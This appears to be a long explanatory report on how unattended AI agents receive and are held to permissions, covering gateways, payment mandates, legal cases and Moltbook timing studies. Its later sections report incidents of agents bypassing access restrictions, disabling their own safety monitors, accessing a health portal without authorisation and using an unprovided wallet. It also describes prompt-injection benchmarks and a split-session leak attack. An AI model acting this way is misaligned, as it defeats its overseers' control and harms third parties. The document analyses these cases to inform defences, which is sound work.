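Sharma and colleagues propose a more precise alternative to scopes, called PAuth, in which the user's description of a task serves as the permission. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their balance at one bank, Citi, from an account at another, Chase. Chase's server reads the task and works out that it should expect a call transferring a quarter of the Citi balance from this user to Citi. Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $400, Chase accepts a $100 payment to Citi but asks the user to approve a payment of $101 or a payment to anyone else. The permission ends when the agent finishes the task.

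Sharma and colleagues built PAuth and tested it on 100 legitimate tasks and 634 calls that departed from the user's request, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. It allowed all the tasks and blocked all the bad calls. These are good results, but the researchers constructed the bad calls themselves. They also assume that the task is unambiguous, that the user has reviewed it carefully and that each server's language model translates it correctly.

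PAuth's assumption about the task rules out most self-initiated action. PAuth can work out the permitted calls because the request already implies them, but "keep the dependencies safe" doesn't imply any particular update. If an agent chose one, this would trigger a question to a user who is away. The agent could still draft a specific task overnight, such as "replace this date library with that one in this repository", for a maintainer to approve in the morning. PAuth could then restrict the agent to that change. This would suit work that can wait a few hours.

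Purchases often can't wait for the user to return, because prices and stock change. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google introduced in September 2025, records the user's permission in signed records called mandates. In that first version, a user who is present signs a cart mandate for the exact items and price. A user who will be away signs an intent mandate beforehand, with conditions such as a price limit and a deadline, and the agent can complete the purchase once an offer meets them. A separate payment mandate shows the card network or bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

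The maintainers of the dependency project might sign an intent mandate that lets their agent buy a one-year licence for a named security scanner before the end of November, for no more than $200. If the price falls to $180 at 3 a.m., the agent can buy the licence then. The mandate gives the seller and the bank evidence that the maintainers agreed to such a purchase. It does little to show whether the agent itself decided when to buy, because a script that compares the price with $200 every hour could act on the same mandate. If the maintainers instead allow "a suitable scanner under $200", the agent has to choose the product, and the mandate is weaker evidence that they wanted the one it bought.

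### Standards work in 2026

When Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the field in April 2026, they found no single standard that covered an agent's permission from when it is granted to when it ends. They rated methods for proving which program is making a request as the most mature. Methods for passing on permission worked in simple cases, but nobody had deployed a standard way to check permission that had been passed on several times.

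The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, already had some relevant specifications. One lets a service exchange one token for another, which Kaul and colleagues build on in their own scheme. Another, Rich Authorization Requests, lets a permission include details such as an amount and a recipient. Sharma and colleagues object that each call would still need its own permission, so the user would again be asked at every step. A newer draft, AIMS, combines existing standards into a design for agents and covers how an organisation creates and retires them. In April it was an individual submission to a working group, and parts of its security discussion were still unwritten.

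The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for logging in, proposed "on behalf of" flows that let a service distinguish an agent acting for a user from the user. The user gives consent by answering a request sent to another device, such as a phone. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with the requests agents would generate. During overnight work, a single request might also wait hours for an answer.

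The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was at an earlier stage. Its cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper that listed five areas of work but didn't explain how to build anything, and its AI centre had begun an initiative on agent standards in February 2026. Surapani and colleagues, whose review runs to mid-2026, also found few documented systems that reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep those actions within what the person delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards.

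### The user's permission and the website's

However clearly a user gives permission, it covers only what the user has the right to allow. The maintainers can let their agent change their own project, but if it finds a fault in the date library, that library's maintainers decide whether to accept a fix from an agent. Similarly, a shop may not want to sell to an agent, even if the agent carries a signed mandate.

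American courts faced a version of this question before AI agents existed. Power Ventures ran a site that combined people's contacts from several social networks, and it sent messages through Facebook with its users' consent. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop. In 2016, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit held that a company that continues after such a letter is acting without authorisation under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a platform could therefore withdraw access even from a company whose users had willingly shared their passwords.

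Amazon's case against the AI company Perplexity tests how far that applies to agents. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon sued in November 2025, having told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the store. Much of the argument concerned the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would show when the assistant was active and so allow Amazon to block it. Amazon accused Perplexity of disguising the assistant as a human shopper.

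In March 2026, a district judge temporarily barred the Comet assistant from Amazon. She found strong evidence that it had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban on 4 August. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* describes the decision as the first federal appeals ruling on whether agents acting for users may access online platforms. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, Judge Milan Smith (2026) concluded that the user accesses Amazon with the assistant's help, so Perplexity probably does not. Comet runs on the user's own computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but only the browser communicates with Amazon. The court also read the law's "whoever" to mean a person or company, and considered the assistant a tool. It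 distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the judges in that case had assumed without discussion that the company had gained access.

The court decided only who was entering Amazon's computers. It did not decide whether Amazon may turn an agent away, so the ruling does not establish that a user's permission overrides a website's. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that claims under contract law, tort law and other statutes remain open, and that the judges said they did not intend to create a new legal regime for agents. It also advises companies to avoid direct connections between their servers and the websites their agents use.

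That advice is hard to follow for an agent that works while the user's laptop is closed. OpenAI's dots and Google's Spark run on computers in the cloud, so the company may connect to the website without going through a user's machine. The court also relied on the fact that users direct the assistant to carry out specific tasks. If an agent decides by itself to visit a shop, based on an objective set months ago, it is harder to say that the user visited it. The August ruling therefore offers less protection to always-on agents than to Comet, although no ruling in this case has tested this.

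Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider its decision on Perplexity, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the decision in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Amazon then filed an amended complaint, alleging that Perplexity had told the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. Amazon also blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, from its store, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). A platform can refuse an agent without winning a lawsuit if it can recognise the agent.

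Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss Amazon's amended complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). The court then dismissed part of the suit but let Amazon pursue its claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 1 December 2026). It has not yet decided whether Perplexity broke the law.

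## How limits are enforced during an unattended run, and where they have failed

The dependency agent's permission limits the agent only if a program checks each action against that permission before the action takes effect. Other software carries out the model's tool calls, so the check can stop an action regardless of why the model proposed it.

### From a proposed action to its effect

Suppose the abandoned date library turns out to have a security hole that nobody will fix, and at 2:10 a.m. the agent proposes replacing it. The maintainers' permission requires approval for replacing a package. The proposal might then go through these steps:

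1. The model's reply includes a tool call that names the repository, the branch, the old package and the new one.
2. The surrounding software passes the call to a gateway, a separate program between the agent and the code host.
3. The gateway looks up the agent's identity, the current permission, the agent's earlier actions in the run and its remaining budget.
4. The gateway allows the action, refuses it, holds it for approval or narrows it.
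5. If the gateway allows the action, it records the decision and forwards the call to the code host, which applies its own access rules and makes the change.
6. The result or the refusal goes back to the model as text, and the model chooses its next step.

The gateway would hold this replacement. It would allow an ordinary update to the image library and refuse a merge. If the agent proposed updating 40 packages when only one had a security notice, the gateway might narrow the action to that one. It would then have to report the change to the model, which might otherwise plan its next steps as if all 40 had been updated.

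*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway that allows an action only if it passes all six checks. They cover the agent's identity, its permission (including its budget and earlier actions), the task and version of the rules, any necessary approval, the availability of a log, and the action's relevance to the declared task. If information is missing, the gateway refuses the action. On an otherwise idle laptop, 99 per cent of checks took no more than 0.24 milliseconds, not counting network delays, so speed is a poor reason for leaving them out.

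To decide which actions need approval, Muruaga gives each action *a* an impact score:

*I*(*a*) = *w*₁ × irreversibility + *w*₂ × reach + *w*₃ × sensitivity of the data

Each quantity lies between 0 and 1, and the weights *w* reflect the organisation's priorities. An action that scores above a set threshold needs approval. With invented weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, a draft change request that rates 0.1 on all three quantities scores 0.1, and a merge that rates 0.6, 0.9 and 0.2 scores 0.64. With a threshold of 0.5, the agent could open the draft without approval but would need approval to merge.

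### A written instruction and an enforced rule

The maintainers could instead write "always ask before replacing a package" in the agent's instruction file. The model would probably follow this instruction most of the time, but nothing would stop the replacement if it didn't. Muruaga therefore argues that an instruction to ask is not equivalent to an approval gate outside the model.

A model can also follow an instruction too broadly. In October 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off alerts meant for the company's security team, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

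An enforced rule has different weaknesses. Software can check whether a call replaces a package, but it can't check "avoid risky updates" until somebody defines "risky". Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that systems that turn written policies into executable rules depend on the translation preserving the intended restriction. The gateway must also be the only route to the code host. If the agent can find a maintainer's key on the same machine, it can make the change without going through the gateway. Muruaga's guarantees assume that the agent cannot tamper with the gateway or its rules, which is not always true in practice.

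### When approval is necessary and nobody answers

The maintainers will not see the request to replace the date library until about eight. The software around the agent can respond in several ways in the meantime.

| Response | What happens that night | What it costs the project |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The run ends at 2:10 and the proposal appears in the morning report | The image library's update, which needed no approval, waits another day |
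| Queue the action and wait | The software saves the proposal and pauses the run | The same update waits until morning, and the saved proposal may be out of date by then |
| Continue with other work | The software saves the proposal, and the agent updates the image library | Later edits may rely on a replacement that the maintainers reject |
| Let an automatic reviewer decide | A second model approves or refuses the replacement within minutes | A bad package may enter the project before any person has looked at it |

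Unless the reviewer approves the replacement, the date library's security hole stays open for about six hours. Continuing with other work is usually the least harmful option for this project, because each update is on its own branch and the maintainers can reject one without losing the rest. But the agent must not use that work to make the same replacement another way, such as by copying the new library's code into the project by hand.

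A queued action needs a second check when someone approves it. Zhou and Zhang warn that the conditions under which someone approved an action can change before it runs. By eight o'clock, the new library may have a different version, or a maintainer may have frozen the code. The agent's one-hour task delegation will also have expired. In Muruaga's system, an approval works once, expires, and applies only to the exact action and details that the person saw, so approving version 2.1 of a library would not let the agent install version 2.2.

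Muruaga also measured how the lack of an approver affects task completion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out office, banking, travel and chat tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in the data an agent reads. Across 949 combinations of task and attack, the checks lowered the share of tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person's approval. The missing approver accounted for the 5.3-point difference. In banking, completion fell from 68.8 per cent without checks to 50.0 per cent with refusals and 58.8 per cent with simulated approval. In travel, simulated approval eliminated the loss. These tasks are short, so the figures don't show how the losses would build up over months of overnight runs.

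An automatic reviewer avoids the wait but can make mistakes. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. It works asynchronously, so an action may take effect before the review is finished. OpenAI acknowledges that the service can miss problems or flag legitimate work, and still recommends human approval for consequential actions, which means the dependency agent would again have to wait for a maintainer.

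One reported incident suggests that models can miss unauthorised actions when they check other models. In the incident, which OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, a model downloaded hospital data without authorisation, and the model grading its answers did not consistently flag this, according to the Romanian outlet Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. The grader was there to check answers, not to approve actions, but a reviewer that sees only the finished change request could also miss unauthorised actions.

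### Permitted actions that combine into a forbidden result

Suppose the dependency agent is allowed to read private reports of security holes and to open change requests that anyone can see. If it describes an unfixed hole in a public request, it gives attackers the details before users can protect themselves. A gateway that checks each action separately allows both the read and the request, because the agent has permission for each.

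Muruaga's gateway keeps a record of the types of action the agent has already taken in a session. If *T* is that set and *X* is a list of forbidden pairs, the gateway refuses a new action of type *t* whenever

{*t*, *u*} ∈ *X* for some *u* ∈ *T*

Some leaks take three steps, such as reading a file, copying its contents elsewhere and sending the copy, so the gateway can also forbid longer sequences. Muruaga proves that the method stops every forbidden result that requires a listed pair of actions, if the list covers every such result and the gateway checks actions one at a time.

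The method can block harmless actions. If a rule bans reading private reports and opening public requests in the same session, an agent that has read a report can't then open a public request, even for an ordinary update that reveals nothing. Finer categories of action would help, but somebody has to define them.

In tests, the checks stopped all 544 data-stealing attacks from the InjecAgent benchmark, all of which succeeded without them. When one pair was missing from the list, 39.9 per cent succeeded. Even with the full list, 60.4 per cent of another 510 attacks succeeded. These involved direct harm, often through a single action that the permission allowed.

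Muruaga also tested the gateway against a model under an attacker's full control, by inserting a harmful call after the agent's first legitimate one. Across 609 combinations, the gateway cut the success rate of attacks that sent data out to zero, from 75 to 100 per cent depending on the domain. The rate for destructive attacks fell from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent, and for manipulative ones, such as creating a false calendar entry, from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. The gateway's decisions don't depend on where a call comes from, so it should block the same call if the model proposes it without any attacker. But the inserted calls did not adapt to refusals, as a persistent agent might, and all the benchmarks were synthetic.

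The gateway tracks each session separately, which is the most serious gap for an agent with a standing objective. The dependency agent could read a private report on Monday, save a note about it, and open a public request on Tuesday in a new session. Muruaga tested an attack split this way, and the gateway allowed it. To close the gap, a project would have to keep the session history for as long as the agent keeps its notes.

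### Resources the permission never mentioned

An action can also give an agent the means to take further actions. The dependency agent may spend $5 a night on test machines. Suppose it rents one for $2, and the machine comes with an account that can also publish new releases of the project. The price, provider and purpose of the rental are all within the agent's permission, but the maintainers never considered giving it the power to publish.

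Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, argue that the new resource needs a decision of its own. They divide an acquisition into six events:

propose → reserve → dispatch → quarantine → resolve → activate

The system approves the purchase, sets aside the money and sends the order. When the machine arrives, a broker keeps it in quarantine, where the agent can't use it. The broker then checks the provider's records, rather than the product description, to determine what the machine can do. It activates the machine only if those powers, combined with everything else the agent holds, are within the permission. In the example, the broker would find the publishing rights and keep the machine in quarantine.

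A spending limit can't replace this decision. If an agent is allowed only one helper but signs up for four free ones under different names, it spends nothing. If a provider refunds a purchase but leaves the login active, the agent gets its money back and keeps the access.

Zhu and Wang tested their rules on 60 sequences covering services, usage quotas, computing, credentials and new agents. The rules accepted all 20 safe sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Six simpler checks, which each used only part of the information, such as the amount or the OAuth scope, accepted all 60. Zhu and Wang built the sequences to pass those checks, so the test shows that such checks can miss unsafe sequences but doesn't measure how often this happens.

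In another test with real software containers, both safe cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without authorisation. No model chose the actions, and the researchers did not test a live deployment. The design requires reliable records from the provider and a broker that handles every new resource. If the provider doesn't disclose what an account can do, the broker must quarantine the account, even if it is harmless.

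According to Financiarul, OpenAI has reported that in June 2026 a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not provided and used it for a purchase its task required. The model's written reasoning addressed whether it had permission, but treated the information being public as sufficient. A rule listing approved sources of money would have settled the question without relying on the model's reasoning, as long as the payment had to pass through the gateway.

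### Three cases at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one evaluation, it had to improve the training of a small language model on a public benchmark. Its instructions were to post the results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting past a restriction on outside access and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that part of the job.

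The two sets of instructions conflicted, and the benchmark's rules had already suggested the post, so the agent did not simply invent a goal. But no instruction required it to keep looking for a way past the restriction, and the earlier models' behaviour shows that stopping was possible. Software also enforced the restriction, so the failure was not limited to a written instruction.

OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Withdrawing an action does not always undo its effects, which is a reason to check before an agent publishes anything.

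After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model. In one of them, the model took a series of steps that could each look acceptable but together served to recover other participants' private solutions. The company added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can pause them and alert the user. It then replayed a small set of earlier situations and reported that the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones, but it gave no rates. If the monitor pauses an overnight run, the work waits until the user wakes up.

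The model in the GitHub case was doing one long task, not serving a standing objective across many runs, so the case doesn't show whether an agent that starts up each night would behave the same way. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Short nightly runs that reload the instructions might reduce that problem, although the agent's own notes could still mislead it.

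The second case concerns a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents released in parliament, reports that an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to the portal on 19 June 2026, Australian time, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI wrote in its notification email that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. In a statement quoted by Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the company said its models had been trying to look up answers and "took actions we did not intend".

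OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, almost eight weeks later, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and the agency's security team first saw the message the next day. The portal's own defences had not raised an alarm, and the Australian prime minister said the investigation would examine why.

BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the incident happened during a training exercise in which models answered questions about health data and government spending. The agent was working on a research task that someone had set, and nothing in these accounts suggests it had a standing objective. After the portal refused its request, the agent tried to get the data another way, which is evidence that it chose its own methods. This doesn't show that the agent would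 have started such research without being given a question, or returned to it in a later run.

In the third case, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision is evidence about the model's reliability, but it doesn't show whether the tests involved standing objectives or single tasks, or whether an outside gateway would have stopped the unauthorised actions.

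OpenAI has since disclosed four more incidents. It rated two of them as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). The agent that switched off the security alerts was one of two that weakened or removed monitoring during internal coding jobs in October. These incidents affected no outside parties (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts*, 2026). OpenAI had no satisfying explanation for them, and over-eager obedience and a tendency to avoid monitoring both remained possible causes.

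*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation organisation METR, draws on various sources to list 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. Of these, 25 involve both overreach and deception. The catalogue shows that such behaviour has occurred in more than a few cases, but it can't be used to calculate a failure rate because nobody has counted the comparable runs in which agents stayed within their limits.

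## What activity times reveal: the Moltbook studies

Outsiders usually can't read an agent's instructions or stored records, but they can often see when it acted. The largest attempt to learn from these times concerns Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened on 28 January 2026. People could read the forum but were not supposed to write on it. An agent could post, comment and vote once its owner had registered it and confirmed ownership with a post on Twitter. *Agents in the Wild*, by Zhang, Mei and colleagues, covers nine days in which the forum grew from 149 to 27,269 agents, which wrote about 137,000 posts and 345,000 comments.

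In some posts that became famous, agents discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) recounts how people quickly began to doubt who had written these posts. The security firm Wiz found that the site's database was open to anyone, and that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. The news site 404 Media found that a person could use the exposed system to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts, or to posts that did not exist.

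Other critics doubted that even the posts written by agents were autonomous. Schneier (2026), in *On Moltbook*, quotes *MIT Technology Review*, which called them "more puppetry than autonomy" because people create the accounts and write the prompts. In the same article, Cobus Greyling of the software firm Kore.ai says that "nothing happens without explicit human direction". But an owner who configures an agent doesn't necessarily choose its posts. Activity times can help show only whether a person prompted a post around the time it appeared.

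### Scoring accounts by regularity

Ning Li, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, based a test on the heartbeat. Moltbook's instruction file had agents visit the forum at intervals of four hours or more. An agent that follows such a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, Li reasoned, whereas a person may prompt an agent at any moment. The test measures evenness with the coefficient of variation of the intervals between an account's posts:

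coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

The standard deviation measures how far the intervals typically lie from their mean. If an account waits 4, 4, 8 and 4 hours between posts, the mean is 5 hours, the standard deviation is 1.73 hours and the coefficient is 0.35. The coefficient is 0 for perfectly even intervals and, in the long run, 1 for posts made at random moments with a constant average rate. The test is sensible in principle because people tend to do several things in a burst and then nothing for hours, which pushes the coefficient above 1.

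The expanded version of the study covers 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over fourteen days. Only 9,838 agents had the five posts needed for a score. Under the study's cutoffs, the 15.3 per cent of these with a coefficient below 0.5 count as autonomous, the 54.8 per cent above 1.0 count as human-influenced, and the remaining 29.9 per cent are mixed. The autonomous group is about 1,510 accounts, or 2.7 per cent of all agents in the data.

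These shares depend heavily on the counting method. In the first version, Li had fewer days of data, required only three posts per author, and classified 26.5 per cent of 7,807 authors as autonomous and 36.8 per cent as human-influenced. When the expanded study scored shorter periods separately, the autonomous share ranged from 9.2 per cent around the end of January to 47.9 per cent in early February. Different accounts were active in each period, so some of that change may be real, but a reader should not take 15.3 per cent as a stable figure for the forum.

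### What silence does to the score

A script that posts every four hours has a coefficient of 0, so the study would classify it as autonomous. It would do the same for an agent that a person prompts at nine every morning. A low coefficient is good evidence of a routine, and the most regular accounts very probably ran on a timer. But a timer doesn't show whether a model chose anything, as with the nightly dependency script.

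The score is also biased against agents that use their freedom to do nothing. Suppose an agent wakes every *τ* hours and posts at each heartbeat with the same probability *p*, regardless of what it did before. The number of heartbeats from one post to the next, *N*, then follows what statisticians call a geometric distribution:

P(*N* = *k*) = (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻¹ × *p*

Its mean is 1/*p* and its standard deviation is √(1 − *p*)/*p*. Multiplying both by *τ* converts them to hours, and *τ* cancels when one is divided by the other:

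coefficient = (*τ*√(1 − *p*)/*p*) / (*τ*/*p*) = √(1 − *p*)

The coefficient, √(1 − *p*), is below 0.5 only if *p* exceeds 0.75. An agent that posts at 90 per cent of its heartbeats has a coefficient of √0.1, or about 0.32, and is classed as autonomous. One that posts at 25 per cent of them has a coefficient of √0.75, or about 0.87, and falls in the mixed group. Both agents woke on the same timer and nobody prompted either of them, but the second found something worth posting less often.

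In the HALO benchmark, the two best models chose not to intervene in almost a third of cases. An agent that skipped heartbeats at that rate would score about 0.56 and fall outside the autonomous group. An even more restrained agent, with a 5 per cent chance of posting at each four-hourly heartbeat, would write about four posts in a fortnight, one short of the minimum for a score.

Five posts is also a small sample for estimating the coefficient. An agent with a one in two chance of posting at each heartbeat has an expected coefficient of about 0.71, but if we have only five of its posts, there is a one in sixteen chance that they fall on consecutive heartbeats and give a coefficient of 0.

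Under this model the coefficient never rises above 1, however seldom the agent posts. Silence at a constant rate can therefore put an autonomous agent in the mixed group, but it can't explain why 54.8 per cent of scored accounts were above 1. People may well have been prompting many of those accounts, but other things can also raise the coefficient above 1. For example, Moltbook went offline for some days in the middle of the study, which left a long gap in the record of every account that posted both before and after. The published method removes intervals shorter than one second but includes no stated adjustment for this gap.

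The effect can be large. Suppose a script posts exactly every four hours and has 60 normal intervals and one of 44 hours, the shutdown length reported in the study. Its mean interval is 4.66 hours and its standard deviation is 5.08 hours, so its coefficient of variation is 1.09. If the gap was 68 hours, the coefficient is 1.61. In both cases, the script would be classified as human-influenced even though it never missed a scheduled post while the site was up.

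| What produces the posts | Coefficient | Group under the study's cut-offs |
|---|---|---|
| A script that posts every four hours | 0 | Autonomous |
| A person who prompts an agent at nine each morning | Near 0 | Autonomous |
| An agent that posts at 90 per cent of its heartbeats | 0.32 | Autonomous |
| An agent that posts at 25 per cent of its heartbeats | 0.87 | Mixed |
| A script that posts every four hours, with one 44-hour gap | 1.09 | Human-influenced |

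A script can act at irregular intervals even without an outage. The nightly dependency script opens a change request only if it finds a new version and the tests pass, so its requests may come a day apart and then a week apart.

The autonomous accounts also posted a median of 11.3 times a day, whereas an agent that visits every four hours and posts once per visit would post six times. Many of these accounts must therefore have run on a shorter timer or posted more than once per visit. They may have been agents on OpenClaw's default 30-minute heartbeat or ordinary scripts, and the coefficient is the same for both.

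### The shutdown as a test

A score like this needs to be checked against accounts that are known to run in a particular way. The study had no such accounts, as noted in its list of limitations. Wilson and colleagues' thirteen agents would have been a better place to start, because the researchers woke them with cron jobs and knew what had triggered each run.

In the first version, Li reported that other signs of human involvement were consistent with the timing. For instance, posts from irregular accounts scored higher for promotional language, and the accounts' owners were more likely to have Twitter accounts with no followers. In the expanded data, timing was no longer associated with content. That left the shutdown as the main evidence that the coefficient measures human involvement.

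When Moltbook came back online, the old login credentials no longer worked. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent of all accounts. Li takes this as confirmation that people were operating the irregular accounts, since those people would have returned first.

But Li notes that every agent, including the regular ones, needed a human to log it in again. The six-hour figure therefore measures how soon owners noticed that the site was back. Someone prompting an agent by hand would probably notice early, which fits Li's interpretation, but so would an owner who checked the forum constantly and let the agent choose what to write.

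The long gap is also a problem because it raises the coefficient for accounts that posted before the shutdown and again soon after it, but not for accounts that stopped for good at the shutdown. If the study left the gap in, some accounts were irregular because they had returned, and the comparison would favour Li's conclusion even if nobody had prompted any posts.

The expanded version also gives a different account of which agents came back first. According to its abstract, the human-influenced agents did, but according to its results, agents driven by heartbeats "required no manual reconfiguration" and resumed before their human operators did. The expanded version uses this to explain the autonomous share of 47.9 per cent on 3 to 6 February. Both groups cannot have returned first, although the figures might be compatible if attentive owners dominated the first six hours and regular posters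 the next three days. The claim that some agents needed no human still contradicts the description of the reset.

Some of the numbers also need correcting. The expanded version puts the human-influenced share at 54.8 per cent but still compares the early returners with the old figure of 36.9 per cent. It also repeats that the shutdown lasted 44 hours, although its timestamps, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are almost 68 hours apart. The most likely explanation is a one-day error in the start date that was carried over into the revision, since a start on 1 February would give 44 hours and the first version mentions that date in one place.

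Even the shorter outage is hard to reconcile with activity recorded on 2 February. The study itself counts 101 comments by four accounts that day. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) quotes a Moltbook post from the same day, and *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses data collected then from the site's public interface. Perhaps the site was only partly offline, or some accounts kept their access. A test based on which accounts returned first requires knowing when each account could post, and the study does not establish this.

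### Where the famous posts came from

The study's best-known conclusion is that no viral phenomenon began with a clearly autonomous agent. It traces six of them, including talk of consciousness, Crustafarianism and hostility to humans, to the earliest post or comment with matching keywords, and looks up that author's coefficient. Three of the six first authors posted irregularly. The author of the first anti-human post was in the mixed group at 0.881, and the other two could not be scored.

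This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the four scored authors had been drawn at random from all scored accounts, of which 15.3 per cent were autonomous, the chance that none of them would be autonomous is 0.847⁴, or about 51 per cent. The coefficient of 0.881 is also what we would expect from an unprompted agent that posts at 22 per cent of its heartbeats.

The study's second sign is a fall in each topic's share of posts after the shutdown. Anti-human posts fell from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of the total, which the study attributes to people having to rebuild their access before they could prompt again. Posts in which agents wrote about "my human" fell from 17.2 to 4.4 per cent, which it attributes to the shutdown interrupting Moltbook's own instructions, which had suggested the subject. A topic that was losing popularity for other reasons would show the same decline.

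There may be some evidence against a human origin for the consciousness posts. The study traces them to a post of 28 January about error correction in several fields, which it describes as the kind of text a person would compose with care. This is probably the post Lewis mentions by an agent called Dominus, *Error Correction is Everywhere*. That night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous comment. A program evidently submitted those comments, so Dominus was not simply a person typing into a web page, though a person may still have written the earlier post.

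None of this shows that agents founded a religion by themselves. It is reasonable to suspect human involvement, because human accounts faked some of the screenshots and owners had obvious reasons to prompt their agents to write something startling. But the coefficients provide little additional evidence for it.

### Two methods, the same accounts

Luo and colleagues studied whether agents resemble their owners. They compared posts by 10,659 agents with the owners' tweets and found many small similarities in subject, tone and style. This result would be trivial if owners had secretly written the posts, so the researchers looked for accounts that people might be controlling and repeated the analysis without them.

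Their own method uses four warning signs, all based on the time in the eastern United States:

- The account makes fewer than 10 per cent of its posts between midnight and 8 a.m.
- It is inactive for more than 12 hours at a stretch.
- The number of posts per hour is more uneven than for 90 per cent of the sample.
- More than 90 per cent of its posts fall on a weekend.

An account with at least three of these signs counts as possibly human-controlled. The method flagged 942 agents, or 8.8 per cent of the sample. Luo and colleagues then applied Li's upper cut-off to the same agents, and it flagged 2,142, or 20.1 per cent.

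Both percentages understate how common the flags were, because only 4,197 of the agents had the three posts that each method needed. Among those, the four signs flagged about 22 per cent and Li's cut-off about 51 per cent. The second figure isn't directly comparable with Li's own 54.8 per cent, because Luo and colleagues used posts from 27 January to 2 February by agents whose owners had tweeted, and required three posts instead of five. Within their sample, Li's cut-off flagged more than twice as many accounts as the four signs did, and nobody knows which method was more accurate.

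This hardly mattered for their purpose, because they needed only to show that their result didn't depend on the suspicious accounts, whichever those were. Of the 37 statistically significant similarities they had found between agents and owners, 36 remained after they removed the first group of accounts and 32 after they removed the second. That check isn't enough to tell whether a person was behind one particular account.

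The four signs can mislead. If a person in Singapore prompts an agent between 1 p.m. and 9 p.m., its posts appear between midnight and 8 a.m. in New York and look automated. In the other direction, an owner in New York may set OpenClaw's active hours to run from 9 a.m. to 10 p.m. The agent then never posts overnight, and if it also stays silent at its first few heartbeats in the morning, it is inactive for more than 12 hours and shows two of the signs. The data cover only one weekend, which was also when the forum became famous, so an agent that joined that Saturday and posted three times by Sunday night would show a third.

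### Irregular agents and very fast ones

Lewis, a philosopher at Southern Illinois University Carbondale, accepts that regular posting is a useful sign of automation across a large population, but objects to the conclusion that irregular posting rules it out. Her summary is "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." An automated agent may post off schedule because another agent mentions it, an outside event triggers a run, or it has to retry after the site limits its requests. It may also leave gaps when its owner's laptop shuts down, when the owner runs out of paid tokens, or when it checks Moltbook and decides not to post.

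She is right about irregularity, and the formula above makes the last of her reasons precise. Her claim about regularity needs qualifying. Round-the-clock posting on the exact half-hour can establish that the poster is software, but not that the software is an agent.

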